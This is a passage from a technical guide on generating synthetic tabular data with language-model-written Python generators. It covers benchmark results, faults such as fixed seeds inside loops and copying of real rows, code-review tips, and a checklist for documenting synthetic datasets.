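FASTGEN draws each field separately, while the system in *Creation begins with understanding*, from August 2026, tries to preserve the relations between fields. A program on the user's computer first fits decision trees that predict each column from the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives a summary of these trees, without any real rows, and writes ten candidate generators in Python. The user's computer runs all ten and discards any that crash, take more than 100 seconds or exceed a limit on privacy risk. From the rest, it keeps the one whose output is closest to the real columns and correlations.

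On 12 datasets, this system had the best average rank among ten methods. Its average error for correlations was 3.9%, compared with 4.9% for the next-best method apart from SMOTE, which creates records by blending pairs of real ones. The results were less impressive on the hard problem of predicting which lung surgery patients would die within a year. Adding the system's synthetic patient records to the training data gave a balanced accuracy of 0.578, which was the highest of the methods compared but not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

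Some of the rejected programs failed in ways that a language model writing rows would not. For a dataset of blood donors, one program drew pairs of values from a fitted distribution but set the random seed to 42 before drawing each pair, so every donor in a group got the same pair. Its average error for single columns was 28.8%, compared with 3.3% for the program the system chose. Setting a fixed seed once at the start is good practice because it makes the whole batch reproducible.

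Another program, for a dataset of car ratings, stored the real rows and returned one of them with probability 0.98. As a result, 99.4% of its records were closer to a training row than to any test row, when about 70% would be normal for that split. It would do very well on most of the comparisons in the previous sections. The system's final selection step also rewards closeness to the training data, so the system depends on its earlier privacy filter to remove programs that copy. That filter uses a different measure from the one that revealed the copying here.

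A reviewer can find such faults by reading the code, which is impossible with a language model's weights. Even the program chosen for the blood donors skips any group with fewer than four real donors and, if it ends up with too few records, fills the gap with copies of synthetic ones. A reviewer should look for seeds inside loops, lines that pick whole rows from the real table, and conditions that skip small groups. Running the program twice with different seeds and counting the distinct rows takes a few minutes and would have exposed the repeated pairs.

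### What to record about the dataset

Most of the uncertainty about the malware records came from missing documentation. Zhang and colleagues, in their survey of evaluation methods, treat *provenance*, the record of where data came from, as a quality to check in its own right. For a synthetic batch, the documentation should include:

- the model and its exact version, the date, the temperature, and whether the model could run code;
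- the full prompt and schema, and whether each response held one record or many;
- any real rows or statistics that the model or the generator received, and which real records stayed out of reach for testing;
- the generator's code and its random seed, if code drew any of the values;
- the number of records requested, returned and removed by each filter, separately for each class;
- every repair, with the number of records it changed;
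- the request that produced each record and its group of near-duplicates, so that others can split the data safely;
- the number of distinct items as well as the total;
- the result of each check, with the margin and the size of the reference data;
- the uses that the checks support, and those that nobody has tested.

The dataset should also have a field that marks every record as synthetic. Someone can easily copy a table without its documentation, and an unmarked synthetic patient record looks just like a real one.
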